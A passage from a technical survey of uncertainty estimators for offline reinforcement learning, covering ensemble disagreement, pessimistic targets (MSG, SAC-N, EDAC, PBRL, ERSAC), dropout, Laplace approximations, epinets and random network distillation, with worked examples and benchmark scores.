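| Leave-one-out KL divergence | KL(pᵢ ‖ p₋ᵢ), with i chosen at random | Epistemic, relative to predicted noise |
| Jensen-Rényi divergence | H(average of the pᵢ) − average of H(pᵢ) | Epistemic, relative to predicted noise |

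The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and p₋ᵢ is a single Gaussian that summarizes all members except i. H is the Rényi entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For the version that Seo and colleagues use, H(p) = −log ∫ p², the divergence has an exact formula:

JRD = −log [ (1/K²) Σᵢⱼ D(i, j) ] + (1/K) Σᵢ log D(i, i)

D(i, j) = |Σᵢ + Σⱼ|^(−½) · exp( −½ (μᵢ − μⱼ)ᵀ (Σᵢ + Σⱼ)⁻¹ (μᵢ − μⱼ) )

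*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) averages a geometric version of the Jensen-Shannon divergence over all pairs of ensemble members. The KL divergence between each member and the full mixture was rejected because it has no exact formula, and the agent may need the estimate at every simulated step. When two members predict the same variance σ², the geometric divergence between them is (μᵢ − μⱼ)² / (8σ²).

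### An example with five members

Suppose five members each predict how many metres a robot's push will move a block. For a push like those in the dataset, their means are 1.00, 1.02, 0.98, 1.01 and 0.99. For an unfamiliar push, they are 0.6, 1.4, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0. For another unfamiliar push, all five predict 1.00, but the block moves 1.50. In these three cases, every member predicts a noise standard deviation of 0.1. In a fourth case, the means are the same as for the familiar push, but the floor is uneven, and every member has learned a noise standard deviation of 0.3 there.

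| Case | Std. deviation of means | Largest difference | Largest predicted variance | Ensemble std. deviation | Jensen-Rényi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.014 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Unfamiliar, members differ | 0.26 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| Unfamiliar, members agree | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Familiar but noisy | 0.014 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.001 |

The ensemble standard deviation is higher for the familiar push on the uneven floor than for the unfamiliar push on which the members differ, so an agent that avoided high values would prefer the push it knows less about. The largest predicted variance is worse, because it doesn't separate the familiar push from either unfamiliar one. In real ensembles, the predicted variance often rises away from the training data, and Lu and colleagues found that it tracked true error almost as well as the disagreement measures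 did, but the training loss gives no reason to rely on this.

Seo and colleagues prefer the Jensen-Rényi divergence because, they argue, the variance of ensemble predictions mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The total variance does mix them, but the variance of the means already leaves out the predicted noise. The divergence measures the gap between means relative to that noise. If the members predicted a noise standard deviation of 0.3 for the unfamiliar push on which they differ, the divergence would fall from 0.98 to 0.29, although their means would be just as far apart. The divergence is useful for detecting that the members' predictions are distinguishable, but less useful for bounding the error in the average outcome.

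The divergence is also at most log K for K members, or 1.61 for five, so large and very large disagreements give nearly the same value. It can drop below zero when members predict the same mean but different noise variances. For example, two members with variances of 0.005 and 0.5 give about −0.09.

Two of the measures also depend on a random draw. For the unfamiliar push on which the members differ, the log-likelihood variance is about 14 if the sampled distance is 1.0 and about 123 if it is 1.4. The leave-one-out divergence is about 0.7 if the member chosen at random predicts 1.0 and about 3.1 if it predicts 1.4. An implementation would need to average many draws to get a stable value.

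### Why agreement does not rule out error

No measure in the table can detect the third case, because the members' outputs contain no sign of the error. If y is the true average outcome, the members' errors satisfy

average of (μᵢ − y)² = (μ̄ − y)² + (1/K) Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)²

The variance of the means is therefore a lower bound on the members' average squared error, whereas a pessimistic agent needs an uncertainty quantifier that is an upper bound on the error. When all five members predict 1.00 and the truth is 1.50, the average squared error is 0.25 and the variance is zero. The members can also disagree when their combined prediction is accurate. If the true distance for the other unfamiliar push is 1.0, the ensemble's average is exactly right, even though the means have a standard deviation of 0.26.

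Where data are missing, the members' predictions depend on their starting weights, their architecture and randomness in training, such as the order of the samples. Chua and colleagues illustrated the intended disagreement by fitting two members to a sine curve with a wide gap in the data. The members agreed near the data and tended to disagree far from it. *Model-Based Active Exploration* (2018) claims only that, in general, models "could disagree" where the data do not justify a generalization.

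Different starting weights help only if the trained members make different predictions for the input in question. A shared architecture makes this less likely because it leads the members to extrapolate in similar ways. For example, the predictions of networks built from piecewise linear units eventually follow straight lines beyond the data. Suppose that in the logs the block moves in proportion to the force of the push. All five members may extend this line to a harder push and predict 1.00, when the block actually breaks free of friction and slides to 1.50. As with the linear bonus, more recordings of gentle pushes would lower the estimated uncertainty without correcting the prediction.

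*Uncertainty-aware Model-based Policy Optimization* predicts that bootstrapped ensemble members will converge to the true values as their individual errors fall. This is plausible for the paper's agent, which adds to its data after every step, but an offline agent may never receive the data needed to correct an error that the members share.

Giving the members different architectures can reduce the risk. Another option, which *How Good is a Single Basin?* mentions, is to add a repulsive term to the training loss that pushes the members apart. But members with different architectures can still share a wrong assumption, and the amount of disagreement that repulsion creates depends partly on the strength of the term. Neither method guarantees that disagreement will be large where the error is large.

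### Ensembles for latent world models

When the observations are camera images, a world model uses an *encoder* to compress each image into a shorter list of numbers, the latent state z. It then predicts how z changes after each action. The simplest way to adapt the recipe is to train an ensemble of Gaussian dynamics models on the latent states. *SimSR* (2021) does this and relies only on random starting weights to make the members differ.

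Seo and colleagues train a single world model on the dataset, freeze it, and use it to convert the recordings into latent transitions (z, a, z′). They then train a separate ensemble of five or ten small networks, depending on the task, to predict z′ from z and a with the Gaussian loss. They use the disagreement among these networks to estimate the uncertainty of the world model's predictions.

Seo and colleagues give several reasons for not building an ensemble of the world model itself. A world model learns its encoder and dynamics together, so the target z′ that the ensemble members predict would keep changing during training. Its dynamics also learn by matching distributions, which does not fit the usual ensemble loss, and its predicted variance proved a poor measure of noise. Some earlier methods train several latent dynamics models inside one world model by picking one at random for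 each update, but Seo and colleagues found that this gave weaker representations and less reliable uncertainty estimates. An ensemble of world models would also need more computation, since world models are larger than the separate networks they use instead. Their system computes a latent prediction and its uncertainty in under 0.1 seconds on a desktop computer.

Latent states have no physical units, so a difference of 0.26 between two predictions has no obvious meaning. The Jensen-Rényi divergence has an advantage here because rescaling the latent dimensions does not change it if the predicted means and variances rescale with them.

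The designer must also compute uncertainty for the transition, because checking only whether the predicted latent state looks familiar can miss an impossible transition. Seo and colleagues show this with a simulated car that drives into a region missing from the training data. Their world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe, ordinary-looking place outside the region. Comparing the ensemble members' predictions from the same z and a can expose such a jump, provided that the encoder has kept the unfamiliar situation distinct. If the encoder gives it the same latent state as a familiar one, all the members receive a familiar input and their predictions are likely to agree.

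## Training an ensemble of value functions

The members of a dynamics ensemble train on recorded next states, which stay the same throughout training. In an ensemble of Q-functions, the targets change during training because each one depends on the ensemble's own prediction of the next state's value.

If a state-action pair appears thousands of times in the dataset, the members of a dynamics ensemble should agree on it, because there is enough data to estimate the average next state accurately. The pair's value can still be very uncertain, because the pair may lead to a state where the policy takes an action missing from the data. A Q-ensemble reflects this uncertainty only if successive updates propagate the members' disagreement about the missing action back to the recorded pairs that lead to it. Whether they do depends on how the designer computes the targets.

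### Independent and shared targets

Suppose a recorded transition has a reward of 0 and leads to s′, with γ = 0.9. Two ensemble members value the policy's action in s′ at 8 and 12. With *independent targets*, each member computes its target from its own prediction, so the targets for the earlier state-action pair are 7.2 and 10.8. The standard deviation is 2 for the predictions in s′ and 1.8 for the targets, so 90% of the disagreement is passed back.

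With a *shared pessimistic target*, the algorithm combines the members' predictions into one low estimate and uses it to compute the same target for every member. The mean minus the standard deviation is 10 − 2 = 8, so both members receive a target of 7.2.

The earlier pair has the same pessimistic value whether the targets are shared or independent, since the independent members give 9 − 1.8 = 7.2. But members with a shared target all assign the pair the same value. This doesn't affect an agent that uses only the pessimistic value in this case. A designer who treats the spread as an uncertainty estimate, or uses it to define a sublevel set, would wrongly conclude that the pair's value is well determined by the data.

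Independent and shared targets also give different pessimistic values when the members' errors can cancel across next states. Suppose the action leads to either of two states with equal probability. One member assigns them values of 8 and 12, and the other assigns 12 and 8. Both averages are 10, so with independent targets both members give the earlier pair a value of 9 after discounting. A shared target subtracts 2 in each state before averaging, which gives 7.2.

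In these examples, a shared target at worst makes the value estimates too low. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) found in *Why So Pessimistic?* that a shared target can also raise the estimates it is supposed to lower. Most of the ensemble methods they reviewed used shared targets.

### How a penalty can become a bonus

The analysis concerns infinitely wide neural networks, which behave during training like a kernel method with a fixed similarity function. The ensemble members differ only in their random starting weights, and the policy is fixed and deterministic.

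Let X be the recorded pairs, and let X′ be the pairs made up of each recorded next state and the policy's action there. The matrix C contains the weights that turn training targets at X into predictions at X′. Let dᵢ be the part of member i's predictions at X′ that comes from its starting weights and that fitting the data does not remove. Repeated updates carry these differences backwards through the sum

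B = I + γC + γ²C² + …

The pessimistic estimates then equal the ordinary estimate minus one of these amounts:

independent targets: √( average over i of (B dᵢ)² )

shared targets: B · √( average over i of dᵢ² )

The squares and roots apply to each entry separately. The formulas assume that γ times the size of C is below 1, since the values may otherwise diverge. With independent targets, the algorithm propagates each member's differences back through the updates and then measures their spread, whereas with shared targets it measures the spread first and propagates that. The independent penalty cannot be negative because it is the root of an average of squares, but the shared penalty can be, because B may have negative entries.

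Negative entries arise easily when a model extrapolates. A straight line through recorded values y₁ at point 1 and y₂ at point 2 predicts 2y₂ − y₁ at point 3, so y₁ has a weight of −1. If pessimism about the next states lowers y₁ by 3 and y₂ by 1, the prediction at point 3 rises by 1. Unless the penalty for the members' disagreement there is at least 1, the supposedly pessimistic estimate is higher than the ordinary one. A true Bellman backup weights next states by their probabilities, which are never negative, so lowering their values can never raise an earlier value.

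Jin and colleagues' algorithm also computes its targets from a single pessimistic value function. It is safe because Γ is assumed to bound any error the regression makes with those targets, including extrapolation errors. The standard deviation of an ensemble is not guaranteed to bound these errors.

Ghasemipour and colleagues tested the prediction on small artificial problems with linear Q-functions. States and actions had 30 random dimensions each, every dataset held five episodes of five steps, and γ was 0.5. They ran 1,000 simulations and excluded any in which the values could diverge. In 221 of the runs, the shared-target penalty became a bonus for at least one state-action pair, which shows that the fault does not require infinitely wide networks. This count is not an estimate of how common the fault is in practice, because problems with only 25 transitions in 60 dimensions involve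 far more extrapolation than most datasets would.

Independent targets guarantee only that the estimate is no higher than the ensemble's average, which may itself be too high. If all members overestimate a value, by 20 on average, and their standard deviation is 2, subtracting the standard deviation still leaves an overestimate of 18. Neither penalty formula includes the rewards, so the penalty, like the linear bonus, depends on which transitions the dataset contains and cannot show that the networks fit the rewards badly.

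### MSG

Ghasemipour and colleagues built an algorithm called MSG (Model Standard-deviation Gradients) around independent targets. It trains N separate Q-networks, each on its own predictions, and trains the policy to maximize

average of the Qᵢ(s, a) + β · (standard deviation of the Qᵢ(s, a)), with β ≤ 0

Pessimism affects which actions the policy prefers but is not part of the targets. In the main maze experiments, β was −4 or −8.

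MSG can also include a term that lowers the Q-values of the policy's actions and raises those of recorded actions. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that ensemble disagreement could be insufficient without this term when the dataset contained a narrow range of behaviour, such as expert demonstrations only, or when small deviations had large consequences, as with Hopper. They suggest that an ensemble cannot predict a useful range of values for poor actions if the dataset contains none.

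Ghasemipour and colleagues tested MSG on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. Its hardest tasks at the time were the *antmaze* tasks, in which a simulated four-legged robot must cross a maze and receives a reward only near the goal. The recorded robots ran along arbitrary paths, so the agent has to join parts of different trajectories. On the two datasets with the largest maze, MSG scored 72.6 and 71.4 with 64 networks, and 46.8 and 58.2 with four. The best earlier results they compared against were 39.6 and 47.5, from implicit Q-learning (IQL), which avoids evaluating actions outside the data.

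Ghasemipour and colleagues then switched to shared targets by changing two lines of code. On the antmaze tasks, the agents failed completely with either 4 or 64 networks, whether the shared target was the mean minus the standard deviation or the minimum. Results on simpler locomotion tasks were mixed. With four networks, a shared mean-minus-deviation target did worse than no ensemble at all, while a shared minimum matched MSG. With 64 networks, the shared minimum did much worse on 7 of 12 datasets, while MSG's performance did not change. These scores are good evidence that independent targets lead to better policies on hard tasks, but they don't measure how closely the ensemble's spread matched the true error in value.

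The main drawback is cost. With 64 separate networks, training ran at about a ninth of the speed of a single network. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried three cheaper designs from supervised learning:

- *Multi-head* ensembles share every layer except the last.
- *Multi-input multi-output* ensembles pass several inputs through one network at once and read off a separate prediction for each.
- *Batch ensembles* share their large weight matrices, which each member rescales with its own small vectors.

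All three were competitive on the locomotion tasks but failed on antmaze with most hyperparameter settings. This is consistent with the earlier concern about shared trunks. Designs that use less compute and perform well on easy benchmarks may therefore be inadequate when an agent has to combine parts of many trajectories.

### Taking the minimum of many critics

A year earlier, An, Moon and colleagues (2021) had obtained strong results with shared targets in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*. They started from soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains a policy network alongside Q-networks, called *critics*, and gives the policy a bonus for acting randomly. SAC normally has two critics and uses the lower of their predictions. Their version, SAC-N, changes only the number of critics. It uses the minimum of N predictions both in the shared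 target and when updating the policy.

If the critics' predictions are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, their expected minimum is approximately

m − c · σ, where c = Φ⁻¹( (N − π/8) / (N − π/4 + 1) )

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and π is the number 3.14. The coefficient c is about 0.6 for 2 critics, 1.6 for 10, 2.3 for 50 and 3.0 for 500. The number of critics therefore also sets the strength of the pessimism, but going from 10 critics to 500 only doubles the penalty. By the same formula, subtracting four standard deviations, as MSG does with β = −4, would take about 19,000 critics.

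An and colleagues tested SAC-N on 18 D4RL datasets for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert policy 100, SAC with two critics averaged 16.2 and SAC-N averaged 84.5. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a leading method at the time, lowers the values of actions outside the data and averaged 73.7. An and colleagues also found that, on a HalfCheetah dataset, the gap between the critics' mean and minimum was much larger for random actions than for the behaviour policy's actions, as a pessimistic agent needs.

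The number of critics varied widely between robots. An and colleagues tuned it between 5 and 20 for HalfCheetah and most Walker2d datasets, settling on 10 and 20 respectively. For Hopper, they tuned it between 100 and 1,000 and used 200 or 500. Five or fewer were enough on datasets recorded while a policy was still learning, which contain more varied behaviour. Someone who cannot run policies in the real environment has no equally direct way to choose the number of critics.

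Adding critics often improved SAC-N, but Ghasemipour and colleagues found that a shared minimum performed worse with more networks on many of the same kinds of task. The implementations differ in several ways, including the extra term that MSG adds to its loss, so these experiments do not establish how the minimum behaves as the number of critics grows.

### Making the critics' slopes differ

An and colleagues traced the need for hundreds of critics to how Q-values change near recorded actions. Suppose two critics assign the same value to a recorded two-dimensional action, but their gradients there (the rates at which the value changes along each dimension) are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). If the policy moves 0.5 along the second dimension, one critic's value rises by 0.3 and the other's falls by 0.3, so they disagree. If it moves 0.5 along the first, both values rise by 0.4. The critics still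 agree, so the policy can move away from the data without penalty, even if the improvement is false.

More generally, if critics with gradients gⱼ agree at a recorded action, the variance of their values after a small step of length k in direction w is approximately

k² · wᵀ Var(gⱼ) w

If the critics' gradients nearly coincide, some direction must have very little variance. An and colleagues found that SAC-N performed worse on Hopper when these gradients were more closely aligned. Their second algorithm, EDAC (Ensemble-Diversified Actor-Critic), adds a penalty, weighted by η, on the similarity of every pair of gradients at recorded actions. EDAC averaged 85.2 on the same 18 datasets with only 10 critics for HalfCheetah and Walker2d and 50 for Hopper.

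EDAC makes the critics' slopes differ but allows their values to match at the recorded actions. An and colleagues also tried increasing the variance of the Q-values directly, but this failed on an expert Walker2d dataset. At the strongest setting, the standard deviation was 10.6 at recorded actions and 15.1 at random ones. With EDAC it was 1.2 and 10.5, and the return was at least ten times higher. The agent relies on the contrast in spread between familiar and unfamiliar actions, which increases little when the spread is raised everywhere.

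The gradients of N critics with respect to the action can vary in at most N − 1 independent directions, so a robot with six action dimensions needs at least seven critics for them to disagree in every direction. EDAC used 20 critics for a task in which a robotic hand with 24 degrees of freedom manipulates a pen. If each degree of freedom has its own action dimension, then to a first approximation the critics could not disagree in at least five directions, whatever the value of η.

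Forcing slopes apart can also make the disagreement partly a measure of distance from the recorded actions, even where the data could have determined the slope. If the gradients have equal length and spread evenly over all directions, the standard deviation near a recorded action is proportional to the distance from it. The Hopper results suggest that this can hurt performance. With 50 critics, raising η from 0 to 1 reduced the score from 25.3 to 6.7 on data from a policy that chose actions at random, so An and colleagues set η to 0 for that dataset. On data from a partly trained policy, the same change increased the score from 7.3 to 101.6.

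### Training on actions outside the dataset

The critics' main training targets are all for state-action pairs in the dataset, so the values of other pairs change only through generalization. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022) reported that this left the values of actions outside the dataset poorly controlled, even when the targets included a penalty (*Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*). Their algorithm, PBRL, therefore trains the critics on those actions too.

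For recorded pairs, PBRL combines features of independent and shared targets. Let U be the standard deviation of the critics. Each critic k keeps its own prediction but subtracts a common penalty:

target = r + γ · [ Qₖ(s′, a′) − β_in · U(s′, a′) ]

In the two-step case with β_in = 1, the targets are 0.9 × (8 − 2) = 5.4 and 0.9 × (12 − 2) = 9.0. Unlike with a fully shared target, a disagreement of 1.8 remains, and the algorithm subtracts it again at the next step back, where the targets become 3.24 and 6.48. Their average is 4.86, compared with 8.1 without the penalty. Over n such steps, the total penalty before discounting is n times the original, so a β_in that suits short tasks may be far too strong for long ones.

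To train on unrecorded actions, Bai and colleagues take states from the dataset and let the current policy choose actions there. The dataset contains no outcome for these actions, so each critic trains towards a *pseudo-target*, its own current estimate minus a penalty:

pseudo-target = max( 0, Qₖ(s, a) − β_ood · U(s, a) )

The penalty grows as the critics disagree more. Bai and colleagues start with a large β_ood because early uncertainty estimates are poor, then gradually reduce it.

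The reduction matters because the pseudo-target changes with the estimate. Suppose two critics value an unrecorded action at 8 and 12, β_ood stays at 1, and no other training affects them. Their values fall to 6 and 10, then to 4 and 8, while the disagreement stays at 2. The lower value eventually stops at zero, and the higher one keeps falling until the critics agree on roughly zero. In a real network, fitting nearby recorded pairs counteracts this fall. Still, this extra training can produce low disagreement at an unrecorded action even when the data contain no information about its value.

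Bai and colleagues support the method by linking it to the linear case, where, from a Bayesian viewpoint, the ensemble's standard deviation estimates Jin and colleagues' bonus up to scaling. The sampled actions play the role of the penalty λ in ridge regression. With neural networks, they found that an ordinary penalty on large weights did not control the values of unrecorded actions. The linear result explains why the design is reasonable but does not make U a valid bound for a deep network.

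PBRL does not check whether a sampled action is unfamiliar. If the current policy chooses an action very close to a recorded one, the extra penalty lowers a value that the data support. Wang, Li and colleagues address this problem in *Dynamic Uncertainty Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Their algorithm, DURL, uses a generative model trained on the dataset to compute the probability density of each sampled action. It then discards a fixed number of the most probable actions and applies the pseudo-target only to the rest.

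Wang and colleagues chose a ranking because they found it hard to set an absolute density threshold. But a ranking only compares the sampled actions with each other, so the penalty still applies to some familiar actions when the policy stays close to the data, and does not apply to the least unfamiliar ones when the policy moves far away. The density model can also be wrong outside its training data.

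DURL also learns the two penalty weights during training instead of following a schedule set by hand. For the weight ω on unrecorded actions, the loss is ω times the average gap between pseudo-target and estimate. That gap is ω times the disagreement, so for positive ω the loss equals ω² times the average disagreement. Minimizing it can only lower ω, at a speed that depends on the disagreement. This does not calibrate the penalty, because the dataset has no outcomes for these actions from which to measure the error.

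For recorded pairs, DURL goes back to a shared mean-minus-deviation target, so in the two-step case it would remove the disagreement about the earlier pair. On 15 D4RL locomotion datasets, it averaged 84.5, against 75.0 for PBRL. That comparison omits EDAC, whose published scores on the corresponding 15 datasets average 82.9. DURL's gain over EDAC, the best earlier ensemble method, is much smaller than its gain over PBRL and could be due to differences in experimental set-up.

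### Uncertainty sets over several actions

SAC-N takes the minimum over its critics separately for each action, so its pessimistic values for a state can be a combination that no single critic predicts. If one critic values two actions at 8 and 12, and another values them at 12 and 8, SAC-N values both actions at 8. For a policy that picks each action half the time, SAC-N then values the state at 8, although each critic would value it at 10.

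*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (April 2026) addresses this with an algorithm called ERSAC. For each state, ERSAC builds a set of plausible value vectors, each with one entry per action, and uses the one that is worst for the current policy. SAC-N corresponds to using a box as the set, spanning the range of the critics' predictions for every action. The *convex hull* of the critics' vectors is a smaller set that contains only their weighted averages. Its worst case is the vector of the critic with the lowest average value under the policy, which gives 10 in the example.

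ERSAC can also fit an ellipsoid to the vectors. If π is the list of action probabilities, μ the critics' mean vector and Σ their covariance matrix, the pessimistic value of the state is

μᵀπ − ϒ · √(πᵀΣπ)

The radius ϒ sets how much of the ensemble the ellipsoid covers. The experiments mostly used ellipsoids that cover 90% of the critics, which kept a few extreme critics from determining the result. In the example, errors on the two actions cancel, so πᵀΣπ is zero and the value is again 10. All these versions need a finite list of actions. The convex hull helps more than the box only when the policy randomizes, because the two give the same value if the policy always picks the same action in a state.

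ERSAC also trains all its critics towards a shared target. According to the paper, without additional regularization the critics' distribution may collapse to a single value, which would shrink every uncertainty set to a point. The critics would then no longer disagree, as in the two-step case. Suggested remedies include stopping training early and building in prior uncertainty, so the size of the set depends partly on those choices.

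The tabular experiments used *Machine Replacement*, in which an agent decides when to replace a deteriorating machine, and *RiverSwim*, in which it must keep moving upstream to reach the largest reward. Scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for the best one. The Atari experiments used fixed datasets from five video games.

| Task | SAC-N | Convex hull | Ellipsoid (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Replacement, 10 transitions per state | 84 | 86 | 90 |
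| Machine Replacement, 100 transitions per state | 97 | 96 | 95 |
| RiverSwim, 10 transitions per state | 47 | 58 | 60 |
| RiverSwim, 100 transitions per state | 96 | 97 | 98 |
| Breakout | 58 | 62 | 64 |
| Pong | 78 | 80 | 82 |
| Q*bert | 54 | 60 | 62 |
| Seaquest | 33 | 42 | 46 |
| Hero | 38 | 50 | 55 |

In the tabular tasks, the shape of the set mattered mainly when data were scarce. With 100 transitions per state, the differences were small, and the box did slightly better than the ellipsoid on Machine Replacement. With 10 transitions per state on that task, even the ellipsoid scored below the behaviour policy, which scored 93.

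On Atari, both alternatives beat SAC-N in every game, with the largest gains in Seaquest and Hero, where rewards are sparse. The best ERSAC version replaced the ensemble with an epinet, a single network that generates many sampled value functions. This version led CQL 49 to 47 in Seaquest and IQL 58 to 56 in Hero, while CQL or IQL led in the other three games. Each result averages only three training runs, and scores in Seaquest and Hero had standard deviations of about five points or more, so the two-point leads could easily be due to chance.

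## Estimators that do not use a full ensemble

Full ensembles, such as MSG's 64 networks, take a lot of compute. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, argue that even ten Q-networks are impractical at 80 million parameters each. Estimators that need less compute get many predictions from one network, check how well a network has learned an artificial task on the recorded state-action pairs, or measure how far a pair is from the data.

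### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each step. *Monte Carlo dropout* continues to do this after training. It passes the same state-action pair through the network many times, switching off different units each time, and uses the variance of the outputs as the uncertainty estimate. Uncertainty-weighted actor-critic (UWAC), which Wu and co-authors published in 2021, applies this to a Q-function and gives less weight to high-variance samples. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network, but an estimate from 50 passes takes about 50 times as much computation as a single prediction.

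The variance depends heavily on the dropout rate p. Suppose the last layer adds up a contribution cⱼ from each unit, and only this layer uses dropout. Then

variance = p / (1 − p) · Σ cⱼ²

If 100 units contribute 0.1 each, the prediction is 10. Its standard deviation is 0.33 at a dropout rate of 0.1 and 1.0 at a rate of 0.5, although the data are the same. The formula also has no term for the amount of data. More data change the variance only by changing the contributions, which settle at fixed values as data accumulate, so the variance need not approach zero. In *Know what it does not know*, Smit (2021) found that the dropout rate strongly affected the estimate in a small test problem.

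In *DARL*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2023) added Gaussian noise to recorded Hopper actions and compared the resulting uncertainty estimates. Dropout gave roughly the same uncertainty whether the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 or 1. The researchers suspect that Q-values are poor training targets for estimating uncertainty because the values keep changing during training.

### Last-layer Laplace approximation

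A network's last layer multiplies its final features φ by a list of weights. After training, a *Laplace approximation* gives these weights a Gaussian distribution centred on their trained values. The covariance is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The less the data constrain a weight, the flatter the loss is around its trained value and the larger the weight's variance. The designer then samples several sets of weights from this distribution and measures how much their outputs differ.

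For a network trained on squared error with noise variance σ² and a penalty on large weights, the variance of the prediction is σ² · φᵀΛ⁻¹φ. Its square root is, up to scale, Jin and colleagues' linear bonus with learned features in place of known ones. Unlike dropout's variance, this variance shrinks as the dataset grows. But the approximation treats the learned features as fixed and correct, so, like heads on a shared trunk, it misses uncertainty about the features themselves.

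Bui, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Framework for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, apply the method to a policy. Their agent, DUAL, learns from a fixed dataset and then continues to learn in the environment. Its policy comes from a diffusion model, which generates actions by removing noise from a random starting point. They reduce this process to a single step and take second derivatives of the policy's loss, which is

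− average of [ Q(s, a) · log π(a | s) ]

Minimizing this loss makes valuable actions more likely. Bui and colleagues argue that the diffusion model's own training loss would be unsuitable because it may not correspond to a log-likelihood and does not reflect how well the policy performs.

The estimate measures uncertainty about which action the policy should choose, not model error or value error. Its size also depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every Q-value by ten makes the loss ten times as curved, which divides the standard deviation from weight sampling by about 3.2, even though the agent has no more information. Because the loss is an average over the data, the variance shrinks with dataset size only if the implementation multiplies the loss by the number of transitions. DUAL also adds the policy's learned randomness to the spread between sampled policies, so the total mixes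 the two kinds of uncertainty.

Removing the weight sampling lowered DUAL's score from 88.2 to 83.4 on a Hopper task, and from 48.0 to 30.8 on a version where friction changed after offline training. Sampling added only about 3% to the time needed to choose an action. However, DUAL uses its uncertainty estimate to explore, so these scores don't show whether the estimate would work as a penalty in purely offline learning.

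### Randomized priors and epinets

Where data are missing, ordinary ensemble members may differ too little. Ian Osband and co-authors addressed this with *randomized prior functions*, which give each member k a second network pₖ with random weights that never change:

Qₖ(s, a) = fₖ(s, a) + β · pₖ(s, a)

Training fits the sum to the data by adjusting only fₖ. Suppose the target at a recorded pair is 5, β is 1, and two members have priors of 1 and −1 there. Their trained parts learn to output 4 and 6, so both members predict 5. At an unfamiliar pair, the priors are −2 and 1. If the trained parts still output 4 and 6, the members predict 2 and 7.

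Ensemble members can share most of a network. Smit used several heads on a shared trunk and added the output of a frozen prior network to each head. If the prior networks take the state itself as input, the heads' predictions can differ even when the trunk maps an unfamiliar state to nearly the same features as a familiar one.

The designer controls how large the disagreement is by choosing β. With β = 3 in the example, the members predict −4 and 11, a gap of 15 instead of 5. Smit found that β strongly affected the uncertainty estimate in a small test problem, but returns did not differ significantly between β = 3 and β = 10 in a tuning experiment on simplified Atari games. Returns are therefore a weak guide to whether β gives the right amount of uncertainty. The method fails if fₖ generalizes so well that it cancels the prior's variation even away from the data.

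An *epinet*, also from Osband and co-authors, replaces the separate members with an extra input z, called the index. The agent draws z at random, usually from a normal distribution, and the network returns a different prediction for each draw. In a minimal version with a single number as the index,

q(s, a, z) = μ(s, a) + z · [ f(s, a) + p(s, a) ]

For an index z, the prediction is μ + z(f + p), where μ is the ordinary prediction, f is trainable and p is a fixed random prior. If μ is 5 and f + p is 2 at some state-action pair, then indices of −1, 0 and 1 give predictions of 3, 5 and 7. In the usual design, z is a list of numbers, and a small network combines it with features from the main network. Each extra prediction requires only another pass through the small network.

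*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* treats an ordinary ensemble as a special case in which z is the number of the member. ERSAC draws an index for each update and trains the resulting prediction towards a target y that does not depend on z. For the minimal epinet, if z has mean 0 and variance 1, the average loss is

average over z of (q − y)² = (μ − y)² + (f + p)²

The second term trains f to cancel p at recorded pairs, so predictions for different indices become more similar there. The predictions can still differ at pairs with no data, where nothing directly trains f to cancel p.

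The same formula shows how an epinet can become overconfident. With enough training, f can cancel p even at a pair that appears only once, although one noisy sample is weak evidence of the average outcome. One remedy is to add artificial noise that depends on z to each target, so that different indices fit different targets. An epinet that uses the main network's features as input can also be overconfident at an unfamiliar pair if its features resemble those of pairs in the dataset.

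### Random network distillation

*Random network distillation* (RND) uses the cancelling task on its own. A target network with fixed random weights turns each state-action pair into a list of numbers. A predictor network learns to reproduce these numbers on the recorded pairs, and its error is the measure of novelty:

b(s, a) = ‖ predictor(s, a) − target(s, a) ‖²

Burda and co-authors introduced random network distillation (RND) in 2018 to encourage exploration. It uses two networks, only one of which is trained, and needs a single pass through each. Because RND uses no rewards or next states, environment noise cannot raise the estimate, but the estimate also does not account for the extra samples needed when outcomes are noisy.

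In a linear version, the target is φᵀv, where the random weights v each have mean 0 and variance 1, and the predictor is trained by ridge regression. The predictor's weights then differ from v by λΛ⁻¹v, so its squared error, averaged over v, is λ² · φᵀΛ⁻²φ. In the earlier example with 99 samples at (1, 0), the square root of this average is 0.01 at (1, 0), 1.0 at (0, 1) and 0.1 at (10, 0). The linear bonus at those points was 0.1β, 1.0β and 1.0β.

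For a pair with its own feature and λ = 1, increasing the number of samples from 4 to 400 reduces the linear bonus about ninefold but the RND error about eightyfold. The RND target has no noise, so the error falls much faster than uncertainty about a noisy reward would.

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, criticize RND for allocating its bonus inconsistently. Their version trains on a distribution of random networks and implicitly includes pseudo-counts. This remedy is plausible because a predictor needs repeated samples to average varying targets well. They report that their version outperforms the original RND and also works as a penalty on D4RL's offline tasks.

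### Can RND detect unfamiliar actions?

Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, tested RND on data from a partly trained Walker2d policy. They kept the recorded states but replaced the actions with random ones, actions recorded in other states, or noisy copies of the originals. The RND error was nearly the same for the recorded and altered actions. They suggested that random networks may not extract meaningful features from continuous states and actions, although they do from images.

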